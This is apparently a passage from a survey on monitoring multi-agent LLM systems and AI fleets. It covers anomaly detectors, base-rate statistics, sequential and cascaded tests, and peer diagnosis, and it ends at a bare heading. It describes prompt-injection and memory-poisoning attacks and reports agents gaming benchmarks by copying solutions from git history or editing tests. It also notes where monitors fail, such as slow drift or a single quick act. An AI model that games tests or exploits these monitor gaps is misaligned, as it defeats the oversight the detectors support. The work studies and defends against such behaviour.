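x̃ = x + α · ‖x‖ · ε / ‖ε‖

*x* is the original vector, ‖x‖ is its length and *ε* is a random direction. When *α* is 0.8, the noise is 80% as long as the vector. Training then pulls the normal agents' vectors together and pushes the noisy ones away.

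The tests used three kinds of attack: changing an agent's instructions, planting commands in what its tools returned, and putting false information into its memory. Miao and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the ranking score from Mehta's experiment on agents' confidence, on which guessing would score 0.5. BlindGuard scored between 0.60 and 0.94. G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that learns from labelled attacks, scored at least 0.94. But G-Safeguard did worse than BlindGuard when it had trained only on changed instructions and was tested on false memories, scoring 0.60 to 0.64 against BlindGuard's 0.73 to 0.79.

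Once the detector flags an agent, the system cuts its connections. Among agents connected in a star network and answering common-sense questions, attacks that changed the instructions succeeded 50% of the time after three rounds without a defence and 22% with one. For attacks that used false memories, the detector reduced the success rate from 30% to 6% in groups of 20 agents and from 21% to 4% in groups of 50, although the results for these larger groups do not include how many attackers it found.

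Exactly three agents were under attack, and the detector always flagged the three with the highest scores. This made the tests easier than real use, where an operator would not know the number of agents under attack. A variant that flagged every agent above a fixed score did about as well in some tests and worse in others. With false memories in a star, for example, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the variant, compared with 9% against the original. In groups with no attacker, where every flag is false, always flagging three agents lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But those agents were all answering the same quiz question, so the group could easily spare a few of them.

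Miao and colleagues also looked at the detector's individual mistakes. On a question about how likely it was that a boy called Marcus would have to hand in his homework, the detector flagged honest agents that set out the calculation in an unusual way or made an extra assumption. It missed attackers that stayed on the subject and raised plausible objections in ordinary language, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework too.

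### Looking at single words

An attacker may hide one harmful instruction in an otherwise ordinary message, and a single vector for the whole message can obscure it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a vector for each token. Its detector, XG-Guard, averages the vectors in a conversation to get the conversation's "theme" and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It trains only on normal conversations, learning to place agents close to the theme of their own conversation and far from the theme of another one.

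The two scores, one for messages and one for tokens, turned out to be hard to combine. With a plain average of the two, the AUC on tool attacks fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, although messages alone scored 0.91. The likely reason is that an attacker's striking words pull the token theme towards themselves, so that the honest agents look odd. XG-Guard instead uses

s = s(message) + Cov · s(token)

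where Cov is the covariance between the two scores, which is positive if they tend to rise together. If they rank the agents in opposite orders, it is negative, and the token score then counts in reverse. This brought the AUC on tool attacks to 0.99. The table gives the AUC in the tests by Pan and colleagues, averaged over the four kinds of network, again with the top three agents flagged:

| Attack | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) |
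|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions, common-sense questions | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Changed instructions, general knowledge | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Changed instructions, school mathematics | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Commands planted in tool results | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| False memories, PoisonRAG data | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| False memories, common-sense questions | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The token scores also show a reviewer why the detector flagged an agent. In the examples, they highlighted phrases such as "find the personal details". They sometimes highlighted punctuation marks too, because the vector for a comma contains some of the meaning of the surrounding words.

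BlindGuard and XG-Guard both compare an agent with the rest of its current group, as the crossregulation model does with robots, so they rely on most of that group being honest.

### Comparing tool calls between groups of runs

A tool call shows what an agent did, not only what it wrote. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of why it can help to look for unusual calls instead of known bad ones. Some coding agents had copied the solution to their task from the project's git history, the record of its earlier and later versions. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a call that searched this history and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit.

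Hodoscope does not judge whether an action is bad. It finds actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, and a person then decides. It first splits each run into single actions, meaning one tool call and its result. A language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out names that belong to the particular project. A second model converts the summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a standard method called t-SNE places all the vectors on a flat map, with similar actions close together. For each of *K* groups, the software estimates how densely the group's actions cover each point *p* of the map, and computes

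Δ(p) = density of this group − average density of the other K − 1 groups

If one model has a density of 0.09 at some point and two others have 0.01 and 0.02, the difference for the first model is its density minus the average of the other two, or 0.09 − 0.015 = 0.075. The map shows areas like this in red, and the reviewer clicks on a few points to read the actions behind them. The software can also suggest a reading order that favours red areas but keeps moving to new parts of the map.

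This led to the discovery of a loophole in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers removed from a software library. The original code was still in the git history. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions in which it searched the history, found the code and copied it. After the organisers closed the loophole, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost 12 or 13 percentage points each.

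Zhong and colleagues also used the tool on two cases of cheating that were already known. They measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the suggested order, to reach the first clear case:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copied the missing code from the git history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, which has tasks that only cheating can pass | Changed the tests | 4 | 91 |
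| SWE-bench, runs of the iQuest model | Looked for the fix in the git history | 3 | 29 |

In the last case, only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions involved the git history. When the researchers converted the raw text of the actions instead of their summaries, the first hit dropped from third place to 31st, probably because the map then grouped actions by project rather than by purpose.

### From a group of runs to a single run

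Hodoscope finds a group that behaves oddly, such as all the runs of one model. To find one misbehaving instance in a fleet, an operator would have to treat each run as a separate group and compare it with the others. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 instances that make 100 tool calls each, and one instance reads a forbidden file three times. Those three calls are 0.003% of the fleet's calls but 3% of that instance's, so they stand out more when the operator compares individual instances. But three calls barely form a cluster, and many other instances will have made three unusual calls for harmless reasons.

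The method would need some changes. It should compare each run with others of the same kind of task and give each run one score, for instance by averaging how rare its few rarest actions are in the other runs. It would also need a threshold, which the operator could set by computing the score for many runs that people have checked.

An experiment in the paper suggests that this would work less well than the original. Zhong and colleagues ranked actions by how poorly they fit the clusters that the other groups form, without checking whether the suspect group had a cluster of its own. The first hit came at positions 4, 20 and 87 on the three benchmarks, even though the researchers had used the right answers to choose the best settings. They explain that this ranking does not distinguish a concentrated habit from a one-off oddity. Misbehaviour by a lone instance will often be a one-off oddity,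 and they warn that it may form no visible cluster.

Unlike swarm engineers, operators of AI fleets can replay the suspect's context. They could run it on 50 fresh copies and compare that group with 50 copies on a similar task. If something in the context caused the misbehaviour, the two groups should behave differently. If the misbehaviour happened by chance, most of the copies will behave well and the groups will differ little.

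### Learning the normal order of calls

When agents do the same job repeatedly, their past runs show what order of tool calls to expect. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns this order from the logs of a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. The logs contain each call, its inputs and its result. The method needs no access to the model, its instructions or its reasoning.

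One of the agents used to test TraceAegis sends patients to the right department of a clinic. It looks up the symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then queries one or more departments. TraceAegis sorts the agent's tools into levels by the order in which normal runs call them, and tools on the same level can be called in any order. It then splits each run into short units. A run that ends by querying orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, because the order of the two calls does not matter. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, for example that knee pain or arm pain led to orthopaedics.

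A new run has to pass two checks. The first flags any unit that never appeared in normal runs, such as a query to a department before the agent has looked up the symptoms. The second flags familiar units under the wrong conditions, such as sending a patient with a painful foot to the ear, nose and throat department. This second check can catch misbehaviour that shows only in the arguments of a call, but it is harder to get right because arguments vary so much in normal runs.

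Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs had steps in an unfamiliar order, and half had a familiar order but something wrong in the content. The best F1 score was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. The same language models scored 0.850 and 0.648 when asked directly whether a run was abnormal. The precision and accuracy for the clinic imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs, or 3%.

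TraceAegis was also tested on a technology company's working system for finding software vulnerabilities, while the company's own staff attacked it. It caught 132 of the 140 attacks that targeted the order of the agent's calls. In one attack, no single step looked harmful, but a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe.

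Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, use more basic measurements, such as how long each agent runs, how many tokens it uses and how often it calls tools, together with vectors of what it writes. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on these records. The anomaly score is the distance between the original and the rebuilt version, because a network that has learned to rebuild normal runs should do badly on a run unlike any of them. The score flags a whole run of a multi-agent system, and a language model then reads the log to work out which agent caused the problem.

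Both methods compare new runs with stored ones, so a fault does not count as normal just because most of the current agents have it. The trained classifiers of Carminati and colleagues share this advantage. But an agent that does open-ended research has no usual order of calls for a method to learn.

### Reading activations

An agent can write an ordinary message for a bad reason, so its activations might reveal more than its words. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Agents Go Rogue* with a system called AcMAS. It uses the last layer's activations at the last token the agent writes, because the network has processed the whole context by then. F1 was 0.95 with the last layer, 0.86 with middle layers and 0.71 with early ones.

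To learn what is normal, AcMAS records the activation vector *h* in runs without attacks, scales each vector to length 1 and averages them. The result is a centroid, *μ*. An agent's distance from normal is one minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the centroid:

δ = 1 − ⟨h / ‖h‖, μ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the centroid is (1, 0) and an agent's scaled vector is (0.8, 0.6), the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. AcMAS would flag this agent because the distance is above its threshold of 0.12. Computing the centroid requires no labels, but the method still needs some because Xu and colleagues used labelled examples of attacks to help choose the threshold.

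When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates the centroid after each round:

new centroid = 0.7 × old centroid + 0.3 × average of the agents that it did not flag

Without this update, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit the update by changing an agent's behaviour slowly enough for the centroid to move with it.

In many real systems there are no rounds, because each agent starts whenever its task is ready. AcMAS then keeps a fixed centroid. Detectors such as G-Safeguard and BlindGuard do much worse in this situation, since they compare messages across the whole graph and some of those messages are out of date. The F1 scores, averaged over five sets of attacks, were:

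| | Agents act in rounds | Agents act at different times |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Graph methods | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The 0.72 figure is for G-Safeguard, but 0.38 appears to be the average of G-Safeguard (0.43) and BlindGuard (0.33). AcMAS is well ahead either way. It wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents, depending on the test. The groups had 8 to 80 agents, with up to 40% of them under attack, and accuracy stayed above 97% on four open-weight models. Checking the activations added only about 0.2% to the language model's own running time.

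### Correcting a flagged agent

BlindGuard and XG-Guard cut a flagged agent off from the others. This can ruin the task if each agent has its own part in it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the agents must find the birth country of the author of *The Lord of the Rings*. One agent names Tolkien, a second looks up where he was born and a third works out the country. An attacker has put a false entry, "England", into the second agent's memory. If the system removes that agent, the third doesn't get the birthplace it needs to work out the country.

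AcMAS changes the agent's activations instead and has it write its answer again. The correction moves the vector part of the way towards the centroid:

corrected h = h + λ · (μ − h), with λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

λ cannot go below 0 or above 1. For the agent with the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a distance of 0.2, λ is 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. The corrected vector is (0.87, 0.39), which is only 0.09 from normal and so below the threshold.

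On questions that take several steps, like the one about Tolkien, groups with AcMAS produced an answer 96% of the time, compared with 68% for groups in which G-Safeguard removed the flagged agents. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 98.9% without an attack to 16.1% with an attack and no defence. With a defence, accuracy under attack was 78.9% for G-Safeguard and 98.6% for AcMAS. Each correction added about 12% to the time for an answer.

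It is a little surprising that this works so well, because at a distance of 0.35 or more, λ is 1 and the formula replaces the agent's vector with the centroid, which contains nothing about the agent's own task. Perhaps a general push towards normal behaviour makes the model rely on what it learned in training, which includes Tolkien's correct birthplace. If so, the method would not help when the right answer is only in a company's private files. An operator of a real fleet would probably also want to keep the original answer and the context that led to it, to find and remove the false memory.

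### What is normal when every instance has a different task?

In most of the swarm experiments, all the robots did the same task, so a robot that behaved differently probably had a fault. In an AI fleet, different instances may be fixing software, answering customers and reading contracts at the same time. If only one agent is reading contracts, it will look odd to any detector that compares it with the whole fleet.

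Xu and colleagues built a centroid from 100 normal runs on common-sense questions and used it on agents that worked with tools such as note-taking apps and smart locks. It flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 normal runs of the new task to the centroid made no difference, but adding 200 lowered the false positive rate to 16%, and adding 300 lowered it to 7%. Building a new centroid is quicker because it needs only 50 to 100 runs of the new task.

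The remedy is to compare each instance only with similar ones. An operator can sort the instances by task, instructions, tools and model version, and keep a separate centroid for each group. XG-Guard similarly measures each agent against the theme of its own conversation. Hodoscope's summaries instead remove the details of the task, so that a search through one project looks like a search through another. TraceAegis makes the expected behaviour depend on the input, so it compares a patient with knee pain only with similar patients.

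Sorting instances into groups leaves fewer to compare in each. Ten thousand instances spread evenly over 200 kinds of task leave 50 per group, which is about the number of runs at which AcMAS's results levelled off. With 2,000 kinds of task, each group would have only five, and one unusual but honest instance would shift the average noticeably. Sorting too finely can also hide the problem. If an operator groups instances by the web pages they have read, all the instances that read the same planted instruction end up in the same group and look normal when compared with one another. It seems better to sort by what the operator asked for than by what the instances encountered or did afterwards.

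### Planted attacks and spontaneous misbehaviour

Hodoscope found cheating that no one had instructed the agents to do. In nearly all the other experiments described here, the researchers planted the misbehaviour, which may make it easier to find.

One reason is that the attacked agents in a test often have the same aim and similar instructions. Xu and colleagues report that the activations of attacked agents cluster together. An instance that goes wrong by itself is not part of such a cluster, and it may go wrong in a way that no other instance does.

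The attacked agents may also have different instructions from the honest ones. In Xu and colleagues' example of false memories, the honest agents are told to answer a question and discuss it with others, while the attacked agents are told to answer from supplied texts and convince the others. Activations at the last token reflect everything the agent has read, so AcMAS may partly be detecting this difference in instructions. In a real fleet, honest instances also have different instructions from one another, and an instance that misbehaves spontaneously may have the same instructions as its well-behaved neighbours.

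The quiz format also helps the detectors, because when every agent discusses the same question, one that argues for a wrong answer has to write something different from the rest. By contrast, the agents that copied code from the git history did competent work with an ordinary command, and a strong language model did not flag it.

A fairer test would give all the agents the same instructions and wait for some to go wrong on their own, on tasks where people can check afterwards which ones did. This takes far more runs than planting an attack, but a company with thousands of instances already has those runs. Most of the effort would go into checking them.

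## Why rare misbehaviour is hard to find in a large fleet

In most of the experiments described so far, at least one instance in twenty was misbehaving, but in a working fleet it may be one in thousands. Even an accurate detector then flags far more honest instances than misbehaving ones, because there are so many more honest instances to misclassify.

### The base-rate calculation

Let *π* be the share of instances that are off-protocol, also called the base rate. Let *r* be the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives precision, the chance that a flagged instance is misbehaving, as

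P(off-protocol | flag) = P(off-protocol) · P(flag | off-protocol) / P(flag)

A flag can come from a misbehaving instance, with probability π·r, or from an honest one, with probability (1 − π)·f. So

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose that one instance in a fleet of 10,000 is off-protocol and that the detector has a recall of 95%:

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 1 in 10,000 |
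|---|---|---|
| Honest instances flagged | 100 | 1 |
| Off-protocol instances flagged, on average | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 49% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. With a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught every case of misbehaviour would still have a precision of only 1%.

The argument comes from Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper about software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every one of these records would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of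 the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore them all. Similarly, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention when a coding agent asks them to approve every command.

### Published detectors in a fleet of 10,000

The robot swarm of Tarapore and colleagues typically had a false positive rate of 2%. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would have about 200 honest members under suspicion at any moment. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a model trained to notice early that a group of agents is going wrong. The model raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, or 240 in 10,000. The general-purpose language models in the same comparison did so on 43% to 98%.

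A high F1 score can hide this problem, because it depends on how many attacked agents the test contains. AcMAS, the activation detector of Xu and colleagues, had a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.04 on common-sense questions, in tests with up to 40% of the agents under attack. The table keeps those two rates fixed and changes only the share of attacked agents:

| Share of agents under attack | Precision | F1 |
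|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The detector is equally good in every row. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a false positive rate below 10% instead of F1. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but 10% of a large fleet is still far too many copies to investigate.

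Choosing a threshold by its F1 score has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues set AcMAS's threshold at 0.12 because that gave the best F1 on their examples. At 0.08, AcMAS wrongly flagged 12% of honest agents, and at 0.16 it missed 15% of attacked ones. If only one agent in 10,000 were under attack, a higher threshold would probably be worth the extra misses.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector of failed runs, but 87% of the runs in its test had failed. The paper calculates that in real use, with a recall of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 10%, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

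In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested several detectors. One that combined tool names with simple measures of behaviour had an AUC of 0.88, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 200 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only 15 of them would be real. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

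The result also depended on which harmless runs were in the test. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 0.12 with only ordinary runs and 0.04 with only hard negatives. Hiding all the tool names, as if every tool were new, raised its false positive rate from 19% to 66%. If an operator gives the fleet new tools, an earlier measurement of the false positive rate may therefore be far off.

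Another of their detectors, which read the full text of each run, flagged none of 825 honest runs. Its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would mean flagging 40 honest instances in a fleet of 10,000. An operator would need about 30,000 honest runs without a flag to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The result was also misleading because the detector had learned quirks of the artificial data, such as how often the text "2026" appeared. On a second benchmark, it did hardly better than guessing.

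### The most extreme honest member

Detectors that look for unusual behaviour also work less well in large fleets, because the most unusual honest agent tends to be more extreme when there are more honest agents. A result that would be surprising in one test is likely to appear somewhere among thousands, which statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons.

Suppose that honest members' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a factor that changes slowly, the chance that one score exceeds *z* is e^(−z²/2). Among *n* members, the expected number above *z* is then about n · e^(−z²/2), which equals 1 when

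z = √(2 ln n)

So the highest honest score grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln *n*. The formula gives values that are somewhat too high, because it leaves out the slowly changing factor, so the table also shows the exact score that one honest member can be expected to exceed:

| Members | √(2 ln n) | Exact score | Honest members above a fixed threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
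| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1,350 |

A threshold of 3 works well for 20 robots but badly for a million agents. A misbehaving member that scores 3 would usually have the highest score in a group of 20, but in a fleet of 10,000, about 13 honest members would score higher. A detector that always investigates the top few scorers, as BlindGuard does, would then usually miss the misbehaving member.

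The number of comparisons also grows with the number of features the operator checks. A detector with a separate threshold for each of 50 features makes 500,000 comparisons every time it runs on a fleet of 10,000 instances.

Raising the threshold keeps the number of false flags down, and it doesn't have to rise far. A fleet of 20 members needs a threshold of 1.6, and a fleet of a million needs 4.8. But a misbehaving member then needs a much higher score to be flagged, and subtle misbehaviour may never produce one in a single observation.

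### Adding up evidence over time

Repeated observation can make up for this. Suppose misbehaviour raises a member's average score by half a standard deviation in each window, a fixed period of observation such as ten minutes. This shift can't be distinguished from noise in a single window. Over *m* independent windows, the sum of the scores rises by 0.5·m, but its standard deviation grows only as √m, so the shift becomes 0.5·√m standard deviations.

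To allow one false flag on average, the threshold has to be at the score *z*(n) that one honest member can be expected to exceed. To detect the misbehaving member 95% of the time, its average has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that. The number of windows is therefore

m = ((z(n) + 1.645) / 0.5)²

| Members | z(n) | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.645 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 3.719 | 116 |
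| 1,000,000 | 4.753 | 164 |

A fleet 50,000 times as large needs less than four times as many windows to find a misbehaving agent. The size of the shift matters more, because halving it quadruples the number of windows. With a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, a fleet of 10,000 would need 461 windows.

The calculation makes several assumptions that a real fleet may not meet:

- The scores are normally distributed, even far from the average. Real scores often have more extreme values than that, so it's safer to set the threshold from a large number of checked runs.
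- The windows are independent. An instance that spends an hour on one difficult file will produce similar scores throughout, and those windows count for much less.
- The misbehaviour starts in the first window, continues at the same strength and lasts long enough. Many instances finish their task well before 116 windows.
- All honest members have the same average score. An honest instance with an unusual task may also score half a standard deviation too high in every window, and the detector would then flag it 95% of the time too.

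The last assumption is probably the least realistic for AI agents. More observation removes random noise, but it makes a lasting difference easier to detect whether or not the difference is innocent, so the operator still has to compare each instance with others on similar tasks.

### Checking after every window

An operator would rather not wait for 116 windows if the evidence is already clear after 40. But checking the ordinary threshold after every window gives an honest member 116 chances to cross it by luck. A sequential test allows for this. After each window with score *x*, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that score is under misbehaviour than under honest behaviour. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the amount is

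0.5·x − 0.125

The total falls by 0.125 per window on average for an honest member and rises by 0.125 for a misbehaving one. If the test flags a member when its total reaches ln(10,000), or about 9.2, an honest member has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever being flagged, however often the operator checks. The test flags a misbehaving member after about 75 windows on average instead of 116, although roughly one in eight would take longer than 116.

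Suppose instead that an instance behaves well for 200 windows and then goes wrong. Its total is around −25 by then, so it would need about 275 more windows to reach the threshold. A common remedy, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, keeps the total from falling below zero, so detection again takes about 75 windows or less. However, every honest instance will eventually cross the threshold if it runs long enough, so the operator has to count false flags per day instead of per instance.

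*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to language-model agents. A separate model scores each step of a run, and after every step the test uses the scores so far to judge whether the run will end in a wrong answer. The user sets the maximum false alarm rate for the whole run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise counts an alarm at any step of a safe sequence as a false alarm. A rate of 5% per run may be fine for someone watching one agent, but it would flag 500 honest instances in a fleet of 10,000.

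None of this helps much against a single quick act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* rates deleting rows from a company's live database 7 on a harm scale from 0 to 10, and an agent can do that with one command. If the command raises the detector's score by three standard deviations in one window and the other 115 windows are normal, the total over all 116 rises by 3/√116, or about 0.3, of its own standard deviations. To catch the act in its own window, with the same recall and number of false flags, the score would have to rise by 5.4 standard deviations. Even then, a detector that reads the log afterwards could not prevent the deletion.

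### A cheap test for all and a costly test for a few

Another way to reduce false flags is to retest the flagged instances with a more accurate method, such as a stronger language model that reads the whole record, a human reviewer, or a replay of the instance's context on fresh copies. These methods would cost too much to use on the whole fleet, but not on 1% of it.

Suppose that both tests have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent:

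| | Off-protocol | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1 | 9,999 |
| Flagged by the cheap test | 0.95 | 100 |
| Flagged by both tests | 0.90 | 1 |

Precision rises from 0.9% to 47%, while recall falls from 95% to 90%. The cost per instance is

cost = c₁ + s · c₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two tests and *s* is the share of instances that go on to the second. If the costly test costs 100 times as much as the cheap one, the total is about 2 units per instance, compared with 100 for using the costly test on everyone.

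The second test, which takes more resources, can't catch a misbehaving instance the first one missed, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low. If the first test flagged 10% of 10,000 honest instances, the second would need a false positive rate of 0.1% to leave only one of them flagged.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic that looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful information out of a model. In one version, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a model that cost three times as much. The small model accounted for 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 3), or 77%, of the total cost. A later version replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations the main model has already produced. This cut the cost by a further factor of about eight, and the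 system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also start with a probe, which detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and uses a language model only for cases with scores in between. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. For very rare misbehaviour, however, it would be better to check the cases with the highest scores as well, since most of them may still come from honest instances.

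Assuming that the two tests err independently often overstates precision. Honest instances that fail the first test tend to look strange, like the hard negatives of Abbasi and colleagues, and the second test may well wrongly flag them too. If it flagged 20 of the 100 honest instances instead of one, precision would be about 4%.

A low false positive rate per action can still mean a high rate per agent. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, screens individual actions in two stages. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. At that rate, an honest agent that made 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if errors on different calls were independent.

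### Testing instances in groups

Pooled testing comes from medicine, where a laboratory can mix blood samples from several people and test the mixture. If the result is negative, everyone in the group is clear. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each person separately. With groups of *k* and a perfect test, the average number of tests per member is

1/k + 1 − (1 − π)^k

The expected number of tests per instance is its share of the group test plus the chance that its group contains at least one off-protocol member. If one instance in 10,000 is off-protocol, the best group size is about 100. The operator runs 100 group tests and then tests each of the 100 members of the positive group, so 200 tests replace 10,000. If 5% of instances are off-protocol, the best group size is five and the saving is only 57%. If more than about 31% are off-protocol, grouping saves nothing.

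A group test works only if one bad member clearly changes the group's result. Averages of behaviour are unsuitable because the honest members dilute the signal. In a group of 100, a member five standard deviations from normal shifts the average by only half of the average's standard deviation. A group test must also take much less computation than testing each member, but a language model needs about as much to read 100 full records together as to read them one at a time.

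Pooling therefore suits misbehaviour that leaves a distinct trace in something the group shares. For example, an operator could place a different decoy password where each group of 100 instances can see it but has no reason to use it. A login with one of these passwords would identify the group, and the operator would then need to read only that group's 100 records to find the instance responsible.

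## Members that test, accuse and rate one another

The members of a swarm or fleet can test one another, so the operator doesn't have to run every test. This spreads the work and uses what each member sees of its neighbours. But some testers may themselves be bad, and a bad tester can clear its allies and accuse honest members. The group therefore has to use the same test results to decide which testers to believe and which members are misbehaving.

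### Testing with unreliable testers

Preparata, Metze and Chien studied this problem for computers in 1967. In their model, the units of a system test one another and a central program collects the results. Healthy testers always give the right verdict, but faulty ones may give any verdict, right or wrong. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, point out that this faulty behavior matches what engineers now call Byzantine errors, although Preparata, Metze and Chien did not have malicious units in mind.

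The program looks for a set of faulty units that could have produced the results. Zhu (2017), in *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems*, explains why it also needs an upper limit on the number of faulty units: if every unit were faulty, any results at all would be possible. With a limit of *t* faulty units, the program can be sure of finding them all only if

- the system has at least 2t + 1 units, and
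- at least *t* others test each unit.

The system needs 2t + 1 units because, with only 2t, half of them could be faulty. Each half could then pass its own members and fail all the others, and the results would look the same whichever half was healthy. Each unit also needs at least t testers because, with only t − 1, all of them could be faulty, and there would be no way to tell whether the unit itself was the *t*-th faulty one. These two conditions are also sufficient, provided that no two units test each other.

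Take five units in a ring, each of which tests the next, with at most one faulty. If C is the faulty unit, the results are:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A tests B | pass |
| B tests C | fail |
| C tests D | pass or fail |
| D tests E | pass |
| E tests A | pass |

B failed C, so either B or C is faulty. If only one unit is faulty, it can't be B, because A would then be healthy and would have failed B, but A passed it. C is therefore the faulty unit, and its result for D doesn't matter. If two units might be faulty, the ring has too few tests, because D could also be faulty and only C tests it.

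Meeting the second condition takes about *n* × *t* tests. A fleet of 10,000 instances would need 500,000 tests if up to 50 were off-protocol, and five million if up to 500 were. Later researchers reduced the number by using earlier results to choose each test. An algorithm from 1992 needs at most *n* tests per round, but information about a fault can take *n* rounds to reach every unit. One from 1998 cuts the delay to (log₂ *n*)² rounds, or about 177 for 10,000 units.

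The assumption that a healthy tester is never wrong is a bigger obstacle for AI agents. A tester can check a processor by giving it a calculation with a known answer, but no short test proves that an agent is following its instructions, and an agent that passes may misbehave an hour later. Duarte and colleagues mention a version of the model in which healthy testers can make mistakes.

### Comparing two answers

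In the comparison model, the tester gives two units the same input and compares their answers, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. In *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes*, Liu, Hu and Gao (2018) state that if the tester is healthy, the answers match when both units are healthy and differ otherwise. A mismatch doesn't show which unit is faulty, so the tester has to make further comparisons. If A and B disagree but B and C agree, A is the suspect. The rule also assumes that two faulty units never give the same wrong answer, which is doubtful for copies that share a flaw.

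An operator can give two copies of a model the same job and compare their answers, but Yagubyan found that two honest copies rarely return the same text. The operator therefore has to compare meanings, which can also fail. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) converted 80 honest proposals and 40 attacks, on ten tasks, into vectors and measured the angles between them. Accepting 90% of the honest proposals required a limit of at least 57 degrees, and attacks of every kind fell within that limit. The language model GPT-4o, used as a judge, caught between 10% and 50% of the attacks, depending on their kind, when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest proposals.

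The paper concludes that no filter based on meaning can work if honest agents vary this much. Ten tasks is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Comparing answers should work much better when they have a fixed form, such as a number, a list of changed files or the result of a test suite.

### Accusations that block both sides

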